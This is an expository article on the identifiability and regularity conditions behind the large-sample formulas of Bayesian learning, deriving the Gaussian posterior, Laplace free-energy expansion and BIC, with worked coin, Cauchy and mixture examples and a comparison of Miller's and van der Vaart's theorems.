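# Identifiability and regularity conditions for the asymptotic analysis of Bayesian learning

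## Bayesian learning, the log loss and the definition of a regular model

Bayesian learning is a method for fitting a family of probability distributions to data. A statistician gives each member of the family a weight before seeing any data, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in. With little data, the outcome depends on all the details of the family and the initial weights, but with a lot of data, the weights often form a narrow Gaussian bell around a single member, and short formulas describe how well the family fits and predicts. Statisticians use those formulas to compute error bars, choose between models and estimate prediction error.

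The formulas hold under regularity conditions. Some concern identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data would single out one parameter value, and others concern the shape of the loss around that value. Many commonly used models violate these conditions, including finite mixtures, hidden Markov models, factor models and neural networks (Wang and Yang, 2024, *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation*).

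### Model, prior, posterior and loss

Suppose that X1, …, Xn are independent draws from a distribution q, the true distribution, which the learner does not know. A model (or learning machine) is a family of probability densities p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a set W of vectors with d components. The prior φ(w) is a probability density on W. Bayes' rule turns these into the posterior, a new density on W:

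p(w|X1, …, Xn) = φ(w) p(X1|w) ⋯ p(Xn|w) / Z_n

The denominator Z_n, called the marginal likelihood, is the integral of the numerator over W. It is the density that the model and prior together assign to the whole sample. The predictive distribution p_n(x) for a new observation is the average of p(x|w) over the posterior.

So far, q need not belong to the model. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, treats the model and prior as candidates that a person proposes knowing they are fictional, and evaluates them against an unknown q. We call q realisable if it equals p(x|w) for some w; otherwise, the model is misspecified.

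Two loss functions carry most of the theory. The empirical log loss is an average over the sample, and the expected log loss is the same average under q:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(Xi|w)

L(w) = −∫ q(x) log p(x|w) dx

With this notation the posterior is φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) / Z_n, so n multiplies every difference in loss. At n = 1,000, a parameter whose empirical loss is 0.01 above the minimum has a likelihood e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times smaller than that of the best parameter. The large-sample theory describes how this exponential behaves as n grows.

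The expected loss also has a geometric meaning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p, written KL(q‖p), is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) under q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Splitting the logarithm gives

L(w) = S(q) + KL(q‖p(·|w)),

where S(q) is the entropy of q, the average of −log q(x). Entropy does not depend on w, so minimising L means finding the member of the family closest to q. Any such minimiser is an optimal parameter w0, and W0 is the set of all of them. The parameter that minimises L_n instead is the empirical minimiser ŵ, better known as the maximum likelihood estimate. (Adding −(1/n) log φ(w) to L_n before minimising gives the posterior mode.)

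The free energy and the generalisation loss both measure how well the model and prior perform together. The free energy F_n = −log Z_n is small when the model and prior give the sample a high density. The generalisation loss G_n = −∫ q(x) log p_n(x) dx is the expected log loss of the predictive distribution on a new observation. The ratio of Z_{n+1} to Z_n is the predictive density at the next observation, so taking negative logs and averaging over samples gives E[G_n] = E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n].

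### The Hessian and the score covariance

Two d × d matrices describe the neighbourhood of w0. The Hessian J is the matrix of second derivatives of L at w0, and it measures how sharply the expected loss curves upwards in each direction. The score is the gradient of log p(x|w) at w0, and its covariance matrix under q, written I, measures how much the score varies from one observation to the next.

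J = −∫ q(x) ∇² log p(x|w0) dx

I = ∫ q(x) ∇log p(x|w0) ∇log p(x|w0)ᵀ dx

(The second integral is a covariance because the score has mean −∇L(w0), which is zero at a minimum in the interior of W.)

Curvature and noise have no obvious reason to agree, yet in the realisable case they do. Start from the fact that every density in the family integrates to one. Its integral does not change with w, so the second derivatives of that integral are zero: ∫ ∇²p(x|w) dx = 0. Differentiating log p twice gives

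∇² log p = ∇²p / p − (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ.

Now average both sides under q at w0 and flip the sign:

J = I − ∫ q(x) [∇²p(x|w0) / p(x|w0)] dx

When q = p(·|w0), the q in the last integral cancels the denominator, leaving ∫ ∇²p dx, which is zero, so J = I. This common value is called the Fisher information at w0. The argument moves derivatives through an integral sign, and Miller (2019) explicitly states the validity of this step as a condition in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*.

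When q lies outside the model, the leftover integral is usually nonzero. Take the Gaussian family with unknown mean w and variance fixed at 1, and let q have mean μ and variance σ². Then L(w) is a constant plus (w − μ)²/2, so w0 = μ and J = 1 for every σ². The score at w0 is x − μ, so I = σ². If the data have variance 4, the score covariance I is four times the Hessian J. Watanabe (2018) adds in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* that I need not be positive definite even when J is.

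### The three results at stake

All three results hold d fixed and let n go to infinity. They appear here without proof.

By the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, if w follows the posterior, the distribution of √n(w − ŵ) converges to a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance J⁻¹. For large n, the posterior is therefore close to a Gaussian centred at ŵ with covariance J⁻¹/n. Miller proves convergence in total variation, which means that the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions shrinks to zero.

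For the free energy, the Laplace approximation (replace the exponent by its quadratic expansion at the minimum, then integrate) gives

F_n = n L_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det J − log φ(w0) − (d/2) log 2π + o(1),

where o(1) stands for a remainder that tends to zero. The first term measures fit. The second is a penalty of ½ log n for each parameter, or about 3.5 per parameter at n = 1,000. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz introduced in 1978, keeps these two and drops the rest, which stays bounded.

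The third result is the one for prediction:

E[G_n] = L(w0) + d/(2n) + o(1/n)

With ten parameters and a thousand observations, a model's log loss should therefore be about 0.005 higher than that of its best member. This agrees with the free energy formula, since (d/2) log(n+1) − (d/2) log n is roughly d/(2n).

Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, generalizes the classical formulas by replacing d/2 with the learning coefficient λ and adding a term −(m − 1) log log n to the free energy, where m is the multiplicity. The classical formulas are the case λ = d/2 and m = 1.

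### The conditions

The following list is enough for the first two results.

1. **Unique optimum.** L has exactly one minimiser w0 in W.
2. **Interior optimum.** w0 lies in the interior of W, so that the parameter can move a little in every direction.
3. **Convergence of the empirical minimiser.** ŵ tends to w0 as n grows.
4. **Invertible Hessian.** J is positive definite. (At a minimum J has no negative eigenvalues, so this is the same as being invertible.)
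5. **Smoothness.** Near w0, L_n has continuous third derivatives, and one constant bounds them for all n.
6. **Prior.** φ is continuous at w0 and φ(w0) > 0.
7. **Negligible mass far away.** The posterior probability outside any fixed ball around w0 tends to zero. It suffices that, outside the ball, L_n stays above its minimum by some fixed margin once n is large.

These conditions are not independent. Miller assumes that L_n(w) converges to L(w) at each w, along with the conditions on J, the third derivatives and the prior. He also assumes that w0 is the only minimiser within some compact neighbourhood and that L_n stays bounded away from L(w0) outside it. Conditions 3 and 7 then follow, whereas Watanabe's 2018 paper assumes condition 3 directly. If every L_n is convex and ∇L(w0) = 0, Miller needs no separate assumption about parameters far from w0.

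Not every condition on the list is necessary, either. Le Cam showed in 1970 that differentiability in quadratic mean, a weaker requirement that involves only a first-order derivative of the square root of the density, can replace the classical assumptions about higher derivatives. For independent data from a realisable q, the existence of statistical tests that reliably distinguish w0 from distant parameters can replace the fixed margin in condition 7. Condition 4 is harder to drop, because a Gaussian with covariance J⁻¹ does not exist when J has a zero eigenvalue.

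The prediction result needs somewhat stronger conditions, because it is an average over samples and a few very bad samples could make it fail. Watanabe's review of algebraic geometry in Bayesian statistics assumes that W is compact and L is analytic (equal to its power series near each point). It also bounds the noise in the loss. If f(x, w) = log(p(x|w0)/p(x|w)) is the extra loss from using w in place of w0, then the mean of f² under q must be at most a constant times the mean of f. This bound holds if conditions 1 and 4 hold, and also if q is realisable.

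Conditions of this kind took about two centuries to develop. Miller traces the Gaussian posterior to Laplace in 1810, Bernstein in 1917 and von Mises in 1931, with rigorous versions from Le Cam in 1953 and Walker in 1969. In 1949, Wald gave the classic conditions for the maximum likelihood estimate to converge to the true parameter. Crowder credits Johnson (1967, 1970) with expanding the posterior beyond its Gaussian term. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) gave conditions for the posterior to concentrate at a point without assuming that the data come from the model. From 2001 onwards, Watanabe used algebraic geometry to extend the free energy expansion to cases where conditions 1 and 4 fail.

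### Two meanings of "regular"

Conditions 1, 2 and 4, which define a regular case, involve only q and the model, not the sample or the prior. Watanabe calls q regular for p(x|w) if W0 has a single element and the Hessian there is positive definite, and singular otherwise. Textbook definitions also require w0 to be an interior point, because at a boundary the gradient of L need not be zero and the posterior may have the shape of only part of a Gaussian.

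Regularity depends on both q and the model, so the same model can be regular for one q and singular for another. An example is a mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians, one centred at 0 with weight 1 − a and the other at b with weight a, where 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and −5 ≤ b ≤ 5. If q is the mixture with a = 0.3 and b = 2, no other parameter gives the same distribution, J is positive definite, and q is regular. If q is a single standard Gaussian, every parameter with a = 0 fits perfectly because the second component has no weight, and every parameter with b = 0 fits perfectly because the two components coincide. W0 is then a pair of crossing line segments, and q is singular.

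As a rule of thumb, Watanabe's 2018 paper associates singular cases with models that are redundant compared to q, as overparametrised models are, and regular cases with models too simple to represent q.

Many authors instead define regularity as a property of the model alone. Wang and Yang require that different parameters give different distributions and that the Fisher information be positive definite at every parameter. Watanabe used the same kind of definition in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation* (2010). The mathematician Daniel Murfet, interviewed in AXRP's episode *31* (2024), explains that together the two requirements mean that any change in the parameter, even an infinitesimal one, changes the distribution. Some authors drop the first requirement. *Squared families* (2025), for example, requires only that the Fisher information have full rank at every parameter.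 *Observable Geometry of Singular Statistical Models* (2026) gives a pointwise definition, in which a model is regular at a given parameter if the Fisher information there is nonsingular.

Either usage can apply without the other. The mixture above is singular as a model because its Fisher information loses rank wherever a = 0 or b = 0. The classical formulas still apply when the data come from a = 0.3 and b = 2, so the model's singularity is not a reason to discard them in that case.

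The opposite mistake, treating a model as regular because it meets the second definition when one of the numbered conditions fails, is easier to miss. The Fisher information at w is an average under p(x|w), so it contains no information about a q outside the model. For example, the Cauchy family with unknown centre w has density proportional to 1/(1 + (x − w)²). Different centres give different distributions and the Fisher information is ½ everywhere, so the model is regular by the second definition. If q puts half its probability at −2 and half at 2, then L(w) is, apart from a constant, half the logarithm of w⁴ − 6w² + 25. This has two minimisers, √3 and −√3, so condition 1 fails. If the two points are at −1 and 1, the expression inside the logarithm becomes w⁴ + 4. The minimiser w0 = 0 is unique, but the second derivative of L there is zero, so condition 4 fails.

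If q is realisable and w0 is an interior point, a model that is regular in Wang and Yang's sense is also regular in Watanabe's, because J then equals the Fisher information. If q is not realisable, this does not follow, and we have to examine L itself for the given q.

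## How the conditions yield the asymptotic expansions

The posterior φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) / Z_n is approximately Gaussian when n is large because a smooth loss is approximately quadratic near its minimum, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian up to normalisation. Some of the conditions listed above keep the quadratic approximation accurate near w0, and the others ensure that the rest of the parameter space contributes negligibly to the posterior. The derivation uses L and L_n for any q, so it covers misspecified models as well as realisable ones.

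### The error of the empirical minimiser

By condition 2, w0 lies in the interior of W, and by condition 3, ŵ tends to w0. For large n, ŵ is therefore an interior point too, and the gradient of L_n is zero there. Expanding that gradient around w0 gives

0 = ∇L_n(ŵ) = ∇L_n(w0) + H̄_n (ŵ − w0),

where H̄_n is the average of the Hessian ∇²L_n along the line segment from w0 to ŵ. (Watanabe evaluates the Hessian at a single point of the segment instead. With several parameters, one point may not work for every component of the gradient at once, and the average avoids this problem.) If H̄_n is invertible, we can solve for the error:

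ŵ − w0 = −H̄_n⁻¹ ∇L_n(w0)

The gradient on the right is an average of n independent vectors, −∇log p(Xi|w0), which have mean zero and covariance I. If I is finite, then by the central limit theorem √n ∇L_n(w0) converges to a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.

The Hessian settles down to J. At w0 itself, ∇²L_n tends to J by the law of large numbers. Bounded third derivatives (condition 5) mean that the Hessian changes along the segment by at most a constant times |ŵ − w0|, which tends to zero by condition 3. So H̄_n tends to J, and condition 4 makes it invertible for large n. Putting the two limits together, √n(ŵ − w0) converges to a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance J⁻¹ I J⁻¹. For large n,

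covariance of ŵ ≈ J⁻¹ I J⁻¹ / n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because I sits between two copies of J⁻¹. In the realisable case, I = J and the covariance reduces to J⁻¹/n. In the earlier Gaussian example, J = 1 and I = 4, so the formula gives a variance of 4/n. This matches the direct calculation, since ŵ is the mean of n observations, each with variance 4.

Watanabe also states the result for the average of (ŵ − w0)(ŵ − w0)ᵀ over samples, which equals J⁻¹ I J⁻¹/n + o(1/n). This needs a little more than the argument above, because convergence in distribution does not imply convergence of averages. Rare samples with ŵ far from w0 could change the average without affecting the limiting distribution.

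The posterior mode behaves almost identically. A smooth prior adds −(1/n)∇log φ(w) to the gradient, which moves the minimiser by order 1/n, while the sampling error is of order 1/√n. At n = 10,000, 1/n is 0.0001 and 1/√n is 0.01.

Without condition 4, the error can be far larger. In the Cauchy example above, with half of q at −1 and half at 1, J is zero at w0 = 0. The gradient of L near 0 is about w³/2, and the gradient of L_n at 0 is −x̄, where x̄ is the sample mean. Balancing the two gives ŵ ≈ (2x̄)^(1/3). Since x̄ is typically about 1/√n in size, the error shrinks only as n^(−1/6). With a million observations, ŵ is typically off by about 0.13, whereas an error of order 1/√n would be about 0.001.

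### Splitting the marginal likelihood integral

The next step is to approximate Z_n. Write D_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(ŵ) for the excess empirical loss. Then

Z_n = exp(−n L_n(ŵ)) ∫ φ(w) exp(−n D_n(w)) dw.

Near ŵ, the excess loss has no linear term, because the gradient is zero there. With H_n for the Hessian of L_n at ŵ and x = w − ŵ, Taylor's theorem gives

D_n(w) = ½ xᵀ H_n x + r_n(x), where |r_n(x)| ≤ c|x|³.

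Condition 5 gives a constant c that works for all large n. Laplace's method drops the remainder r_n, replaces φ(w) with φ(w0), and integrates the resulting Gaussian over the whole space. We justify these steps by dividing the parameter space into regions according to distance from ŵ.

**Near ŵ.** Take the ball with radius n^(−2/5). Inside it, n|r_n(x)| is at most c n^(−1/5), which tends to zero, so dropping the remainder is harmless. The prior density is close to φ(w0) throughout the ball by condition 6. The ball shrinks, but it is n^(1/10) times wider than 1/√n, the width of the Gaussian, so it eventually contains nearly all of the Gaussian's mass. (Any radius that shrinks faster than n^(−1/3) and slower than n^(−1/2) works.)

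Suppose that the excess loss is at least some δ > 0 everywhere outside a ball of fixed radius ε around ŵ, which is the sufficient version of condition 7. The region outside the ball then contributes at most exp(−nδ) to the integral. This is much smaller than the main contribution, which is of order n^(−d/2). With n = 1,000, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, exp(−nδ) is about 2 × 10⁻²², while n^(−d/2) is 10⁻¹⁵.

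Points that are more than n^(−2/5) but less than ε from ŵ are easy to overlook. The proof of Theorem 1 in Kass, Tierney and Kadane's *The validity of posterior expansions based on Laplace's method* (1990) omits them. Kass explains in a later note that the proof covers points vanishingly close to the mode and points outside a fixed ball, but not the other points inside the ball. As far as he knows, the paper's results are correct.

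Neither argument above works in the ring. At its outer edge, the bound on n|r_n(x)| is cnε³, which grows with n, so we cannot drop the remainder. At its inner edge, the excess loss is only of order n^(−4/5), so no fixed margin δ exists.

Kass says that the missing argument "is not hard" and depends on the Hessian being positive definite. It goes as follows. Let κ be the smallest eigenvalue of J, which is positive by condition 4. Since H_n tends to J, the quadratic part of D_n is at least (3κ/8)|x|² for large n. Choose ε no larger than κ/(8c). Then the remainder is at most cε|x|² ≤ (κ/8)|x|², so that

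D_n(w) ≥ (κ/4)|x|²

everywhere in the ball. The remainder may be large in the ring, but it can cancel only part of the quadratic. If ε is also small enough that φ(w) ≤ 2φ(w0) in the ball, then after the substitution u = √n x, the ring contributes at most

n^(−d/2) · 2φ(w0) ∫ exp(−κ|u|²/4) du, over |u| > n^(1/10).

The integral is taken over the tail of a Gaussian beyond a radius that tends to infinity, so it tends to zero. The ring's contribution is therefore o(n^(−d/2)).

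If J is singular, the ring can contain most of the mass. For example, with one parameter and D_n(w) = w⁴, the integrand exp(−nw⁴) stays close to 1 until |w| reaches about n^(−1/4), well outside the near region, so the integral is proportional to n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). The free energy then contains ¼ log n where the regular formula has ½ log n.

Authors divide the space differently. Miller does not use the shrinking ball. In the proof of Theorem 4 (stated below), he combines the near region and the ring into one region, bounds the integrand there by a single, slightly wider Gaussian, and completes the proof with a version of the dominated convergence theorem.

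Crowder (1988), in *Asymptotic Expansions of Posterior Expectations, Distributions and Densities for Stochastic Processes*, keeps the shrinking neighbourhood and merges the ring with the far region. Crowder considers one-parameter models but allows dependent data. Let V_n be the curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum. For independent data in the regular case, V_n is of order n. Outside the neighbourhood, the log-likelihood must be below its maximum by at least a multiple of log V_n. This condition is weaker than requiring a fixed margin in L_n, which is a gap proportional to n in the log-likelihood. But it must hold up to the edge of the neighbourhood, so the neighbourhood cannot shrink too fast. For the leading term of the expansion, its radius must stay above √(2 log V_n / V_n).

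A fixed neighbourhood is sometimes too big for a quadratic approximation. In one of Crowder's examples, the data are the number of events up to time n, which has expected value (1 + n)^θ − 1. Moving θ by a fixed amount s multiplies the curvature by roughly (1 + n)^s, which is unbounded, so no quadratic fits on a fixed interval. On an interval with half-width 1/(log(1 + n))², the curvature is nearly constant, and the expansion works.

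### The Gaussian integral, the free energy and BIC

Only the near region remains. Substituting u = √n(w − ŵ) turns dw into n^(−d/2) du, and

n^(d/2) ∫ φ(w) exp(−n D_n(w)) dw → φ(w0) ∫ exp(−½ uᵀJu) du = φ(w0) (2π)^(d/2) / √(det J).

Taking negative logarithms gives the free energy formula stated earlier:

F_n = n L_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det J − log φ(w0) + o(1)

The term (d/2) log n comes from the change of variables alone. In each of the d directions, the set of parameters that fit the data well has a width of order 1/√n, so its volume is of order n^(−d/2). The three terms after n L_n(ŵ) sum to the negative log of the product of φ(w0) and this volume. That product is roughly the prior probability of the parameters that fit the data well.

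The same calculation gives the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. The posterior density of u is φ(w) exp(−n D_n(w)) divided by its integral over u. The numerator and the integral both converge, so the density converges to that of a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance J⁻¹. Since the densities converge at every point and their limit is a density, the total variation distance also tends to zero by Scheffé's lemma.

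The posterior covariance is therefore J⁻¹/n even when the covariance of ŵ is the sandwich. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved this limit for misspecified models in 2012, and *Variational bagging* (2025) notes that credible sets then generally do not have the right coverage. Watanabe combines the two covariances. If w is a draw from the posterior, the average of (w − w0)(w − w0)ᵀ over both samples and draws is

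J⁻¹ I J⁻¹/n + J⁻¹/n + o(1/n).

The first term is the error of ŵ and the second is the spread of the posterior around ŵ. In the realisable case they are equal.

Grouping the bounded terms of the free energy into O(1) leaves the two that BIC keeps:

F_n = n L_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + O(1)

The sign and scale of BIC vary between papers. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) writes BIC as the maximum log-likelihood minus (d/2) log n, so higher scores are better. Other papers multiply this by 2, or by −2, in which case lower scores are better. Measuring the fit at the posterior mode instead of ŵ does not change the leading terms.

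*Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models* (2026) points out that one could keep more terms by replacing log n with log(n/2π), but would then also have to work out the size of the log prior term. Most people do neither. Their criterion does not require them to specify a prior, but it has an error that more data does not remove.

The step to BIC still depends on condition 4. If J is singular, log det J is minus infinity, so the terms that BIC drops are no longer bounded. Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, computes the exact marginal likelihood for a linear regression with d coefficients that affect the predictions only through r < d combinations. Each of these r directions adds ½ log n to the free energy, and the other d − r add nothing that grows. BIC counts all d, so it overstates the free energy by ((d − r)/2)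 log n. With d = 6, r = 1 and n = 1,000, that is about 17. (The paper's Proposition 3 has the sign of this error reversed, but its derivation and experiments agree that BIC penalises too much.)

### A coin example

Let w be the probability that a coin lands heads, with a uniform prior, so φ(w) = 1. A particular sequence of n flips with k heads has probability w^k (1 − w)^(n−k). This integral has a closed form:

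Z_n = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The empirical minimiser is ŵ = k/n, and the Hessian is J(w) = 1/(w(1 − w)). Since w0 is unknown in practice, we evaluate J at ŵ, which changes the formula only by o(1). For 14 heads in 20 flips, ŵ is 0.7, J(ŵ) is about 4.76, and n L_n(ŵ) is 12.217. BIC adds ½ log 20, or 1.498. Laplace's method also adds ½ log 4.76 − ½ log 2π, or −0.139.

| Free energy | 14 heads in 20 | 140 heads in 200 |
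|---|---|---|
| Exact | 13.610 | 124.687 |
| Laplace approximation | 13.577 | 124.683 |
| BIC form | 13.715 | 124.822 |

With ten times as much data, the Laplace error falls about tenfold, from 0.033 to 0.0034. The error here is about 0.69/n, by Stirling's formula. The BIC error rises slightly, from 0.105 to 0.135, and tends to 0.139, the size of the terms that BIC omits. BIC therefore underestimates the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 1.15 even when we flip the coin many times.

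An error of this size rarely changes which model is selected. For example, a model in which the coin is fair has no parameters and a free energy of n log 2. At 20 flips, that is 13.863, so the exact marginal likelihoods favour the model with unknown w by a factor of 1.29, and BIC favours it by 1.16. At 200 flips, the fair-coin model's free energy is higher by 13.94 exactly and by 13.81 according to BIC. A less convenient prior could make the error larger. If the prior density near 0.7 were 0.1 instead of 1, the exact free energy would be higher by about 2.3, but BIC would not change.

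Laplace's method is more accurate for a ratio of integrals, such as a posterior mean, than for a single integral. Tierney and Kadane (1986), in *Accurate Approximations for Posterior Moments and Marginal Densities*, note that its relative error for a single integral is typically of order 1/n. They apply the method to each integral in the ratio around the peak of its own integrand, and the leading errors cancel, which leaves an error of order 1/n². For the coin, the posterior mean of w after 14 heads in 20 is 15/22, or 0.6818, and their formula gives 0.6804, an error of about 0.0014. After 140 heads in 200, the error is about 0.000016, roughly ninety times smaller.

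The coin example also shows why condition 2 is needed. Suppose the coin never lands heads, so w0 = 0, which is a boundary point. After n tails, Z_n = 1/(n + 1), and the free energy is log(n + 1). The fit term is zero, so BIC gives ½ log n, about half the correct value. Near zero the loss is −log(1 − w) ≈ w, which is linear, so the parameters that fit well form an interval of width about 1/n rather than 1/√n.

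### Miller's theorems

Miller's Theorem 4 starts from the quadratic expansion. Let φ be a prior density on d-dimensional space that is continuous at w0, with φ(w0) > 0. Assume:

1. There are points w_n → w0 and symmetric matrices H_n → H_0, with H_0 positive definite, such that L_n(w) = L_n(w_n) + ½(w − w_n)ᵀ H_n (w − w_n) + r_n(w − w_n). Constants ε0 > 0 and c0 > 0 exist such that, for all large n, |r_n(x)| ≤ c0|x|³ whenever |x| < ε0.
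2. For every ε > 0, the infimum of L_n(w) − L_n(w_n) over |w − w_n| ≥ ε has a positive limit inferior. (In other words, it stays above some positive number for all large n.)

Under these conditions, the posterior probability of every ball around w0 tends to one. The ratio of Z_n to exp(−n L_n(w_n)) φ(w0) (2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det H_0) also tends to one. If w is drawn from the posterior, the distribution of √n(w − w_n) converges in total variation to a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance H_0⁻¹.

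Theorem 5 replaces the first assumption with conditions on derivatives, which are usually easier to check. Let E be a bounded open subset of W that contains w0, and let φ be as before. Assume that L_n(w) → L(w) for every w in W, that L has a positive definite Hessian at w0, and that the L_n have continuous third derivatives on E with a common bound. In addition, assume one of the following:

1. For some compact set K inside E with w0 in its interior, L(w) > L(w0) for every other w in K, and the infimum of L_n outside K has a limit inferior greater than L(w0).
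2. Every L_n is convex, and ∇L(w0) = 0.

Then there are points w_n → w0 with ∇L_n(w_n) = 0 for all large n and L_n(w_n) → L(w0), and all three conclusions of Theorem 4 hold with H_0 = J.

Miller proves that the Hessians of L_n converge to J, rather than assuming it, by using a separate result in real analysis, Theorem 7, which shows that if functions on a bounded, open, convex set converge at each point and one constant bounds their third derivatives, then the functions, their gradients and their Hessians all converge uniformly.

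Both theorems are deterministic and hold for any sequence of functions L_n with these properties. Probability enters only when one shows that the log losses of a particular model have these properties with probability one, in which case the conclusions also hold with probability one. The theorems therefore apply to dependent observations, misspecified models and loss functions that do not come from a likelihood.

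### Van der Vaart's theorem

Aad van der Vaart's textbook chapter *Bayes Procedures* instead assumes that the data are independent draws from p(·|w0) for some interior point w0, so q is realisable. Its Theorem 10.1 has three further assumptions.

The first is that the model is differentiable in quadratic mean at w0, with a nonsingular Fisher information matrix I. This means that there is a vector of functions s(x), the score, for which

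∫ [√p(x|w0 + h) − √p(x|w0) − ½ hᵀs(x) √p(x|w0)]² dx = o(|h|²) as h → 0.

The second assumption concerns tests, where a test T_n is a function of the sample with values between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability of rejecting w0. For every ε > 0, there must be a sequence of tests such that the average of T_n under w0 and the largest average of 1 − T_n under any w with |w − w0| ≥ ε both tend to zero. The third assumption is that the prior has a density near w0 that is continuous and positive there.

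The conclusion is that the total variation distance between the posterior distribution of √n(w − w0) and a Gaussian with mean Δ_n and covariance I⁻¹ tends to zero in probability, where

Δ_n = (1/√n) Σ I⁻¹ s(Xi).

Since J = I in the realisable case, the mean Δ_n is the leading term of √n(ŵ − w0) found in the first step of the derivation. Under regularity conditions we can therefore centre the Gaussian at ŵ, which gives the same Gaussian as Miller's theorems.

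The ring reappears in the proof, in terms of distance from w0. The assumption about tests covers only parameters at least a fixed distance from w0, and requires only that the error probabilities tend to zero. To get an exponential rate, van der Vaart divides the sample into blocks, each large enough that the test errs with probability below 1/4. Taking a majority vote across the blocks makes the error probability shrink exponentially in n. Closer to w0, he builds a new test from the average of a truncated score. This test works because the mean of that score changes linearly as w moves away from w0 in any direction, which requires a nonsingular information matrix. Combining the two tests gives an error probability of at most exp(−cn min(|w − w0|², 1)) outside a ball slightly wider than 1/√n.

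### Comparing the assumptions

| | Miller, Theorem 5 | *Bayes Procedures*, Theorem 10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Any, if the L_n converge | Independent draws from p(·\|w0) |
| Smoothness | Bounded third derivatives of L_n near w0 | Differentiability in quadratic mean at w0 |
| Distant parameters | A gap in L_n, or convexity | Consistent tests |
| Matrix | Positive definite J | Nonsingular Fisher information |
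| Result | Gaussian posterior and free energy | Gaussian posterior |
| Convergence | With probability one, if the assumptions hold with probability one | In probability |

Some common models are differentiable in quadratic mean even though their log loss is not differentiable everywhere. For example, the log loss of the double exponential density ½ exp(−|x − w|) has a kink at w = x, so L_n has a kink at every observation. The model is still differentiable in quadratic mean because the log loss for each x has only one kink, and averaging over x smooths it out. The Fisher information is 1, and the posterior is asymptotically Gaussian by van der Vaart's theorem.

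Consistent tests can also exist when the gap condition on the loss fails. Take an equal mixture of a standard Gaussian and a second Gaussian with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let the truth be μ = 3 and σ = 1. If we set μ equal to one of the observations and let σ go to zero, the likelihood goes to infinity, so L_n has no minimum for any n and the gap condition fails. Consistent tests still exist because half of the distribution concentrates near one point as σ shrinks, and a comparison of the empirical and theoretical distribution functions detects this easily. The spike in the likelihood is so narrow that the posterior gives it little weight, and van der Vaart's theorem applies.

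Theorem 10.1, however, does not apply to misspecified models, and it does not cover the free energy even when the model is correct. Miller makes stronger assumptions and obtains a result that covers both. Miller leaves to future work whether weaker conditions like van der Vaart's would be enough for a result that general.

Convexity assumptions can replace both sets of technical conditions. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) assumes that the log loss is convex in w for almost every observation and that the prior is log-concave (the logarithm of its density is concave). The expected loss must have continuous second derivatives near w0 and a positive definite Hessian at w0, and the slopes of the log loss at w0 must have finite variance. The individual losses can have kinks, so the conditions allow the double exponential density.

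In this proof, one argument covers both the ring and the far region. Rescale the parameter to t = √n(w − w0), choosing coordinates in which J is the identity. On any fixed ball, n times the excess loss over w0, minus its linear part, is close to |t|²/2. On the surface of a ball of radius 4R, this function is about 8R², so its average slope from the centre to the surface is about 2R. Because the function is convex, it keeps rising at least that fast outside the ball. The linear part has a slope of at most R with high probability if R is large. Outside the ball, the posterior density therefore falls off at least as fast as exp(−R|t|), up to a small correction, and the mass there is negligible.

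Brunel still assumes that the data come from the family. The paper uses "misspecification" to mean that the prior's support excludes the true parameter, so its theorem does not replace Miller's when q lies outside the model.

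## Checking that the expected log loss has one minimiser

Condition 1 requires L to have exactly one minimiser. If q is realisable, we can check this using a property of the model alone. Otherwise, whether the condition holds depends on q. In both cases, we must also check that a minimiser exists and, for condition 2, that it does not lie on the boundary of W.

### When the model contains the true distribution

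If q is realisable, W0 is the set of parameters with p(·|w) = q, because the divergence is zero only when two distributions coincide. A model is globally identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions. In such a model only one parameter gives q, so L has one minimiser.

Simple algebra often proves global identifiability. For a Gaussian with unknown mean and standard deviation σ > 0, the log ratio of two densities in the family is a quadratic polynomial in x. It is zero for every x only if all its coefficients are zero, which implies that the two means are equal and the two standard deviations are equal. In a linear regression with known noise variance, coefficient vectors β and β′ give the same distribution exactly when (β − β′)ᵀx = 0 with probability one. The coefficients are therefore identifiable if and only if E[xxᵀ] is invertible, which it is not when one input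 duplicates another.

Condition 1 holds if no other parameter gives the same distribution as w0, which is a weaker requirement than global identifiability. For example, the two-component mixture from the first section is not globally identifiable, but it has a unique optimum when q has a = 0.3 and b = 2. Local identifiability is not enough, because it compares w0 only with nearby parameters and a second optimum may lie far away.

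### When the true distribution lies outside the model

In the misspecified case the smallest divergence is positive, and two members of the family can both attain it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, give an example they call somewhat artificial, in which q is a standard Gaussian and the model consists of unit-variance Gaussians whose mean w satisfies w ≤ −1 or w ≥ 1. The divergence is w²/2, so −1 and 1 are both optimal, although the model is identifiable. This can also happen without a gap in the parameter space. In the earlier Cauchy example, where q puts half its mass at −2 and half at 2, the optima are √3 and −√3.

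Kleijn and van der Vaart also point out that different members of the model can agree wherever q has mass and differ only elsewhere. Let q be uniform on [0, 1], and let p(x|w) equal ½ on [0, 1] and ½ on [w, w + 1], for w > 1. Different values of w give different distributions, but the loss is log 2 for all of them, and data from q cannot distinguish them. Minimisers cannot differ in this way when q is realisable, because a density that agrees with q wherever q is positive integrates to one there and so has no mass elsewhere.

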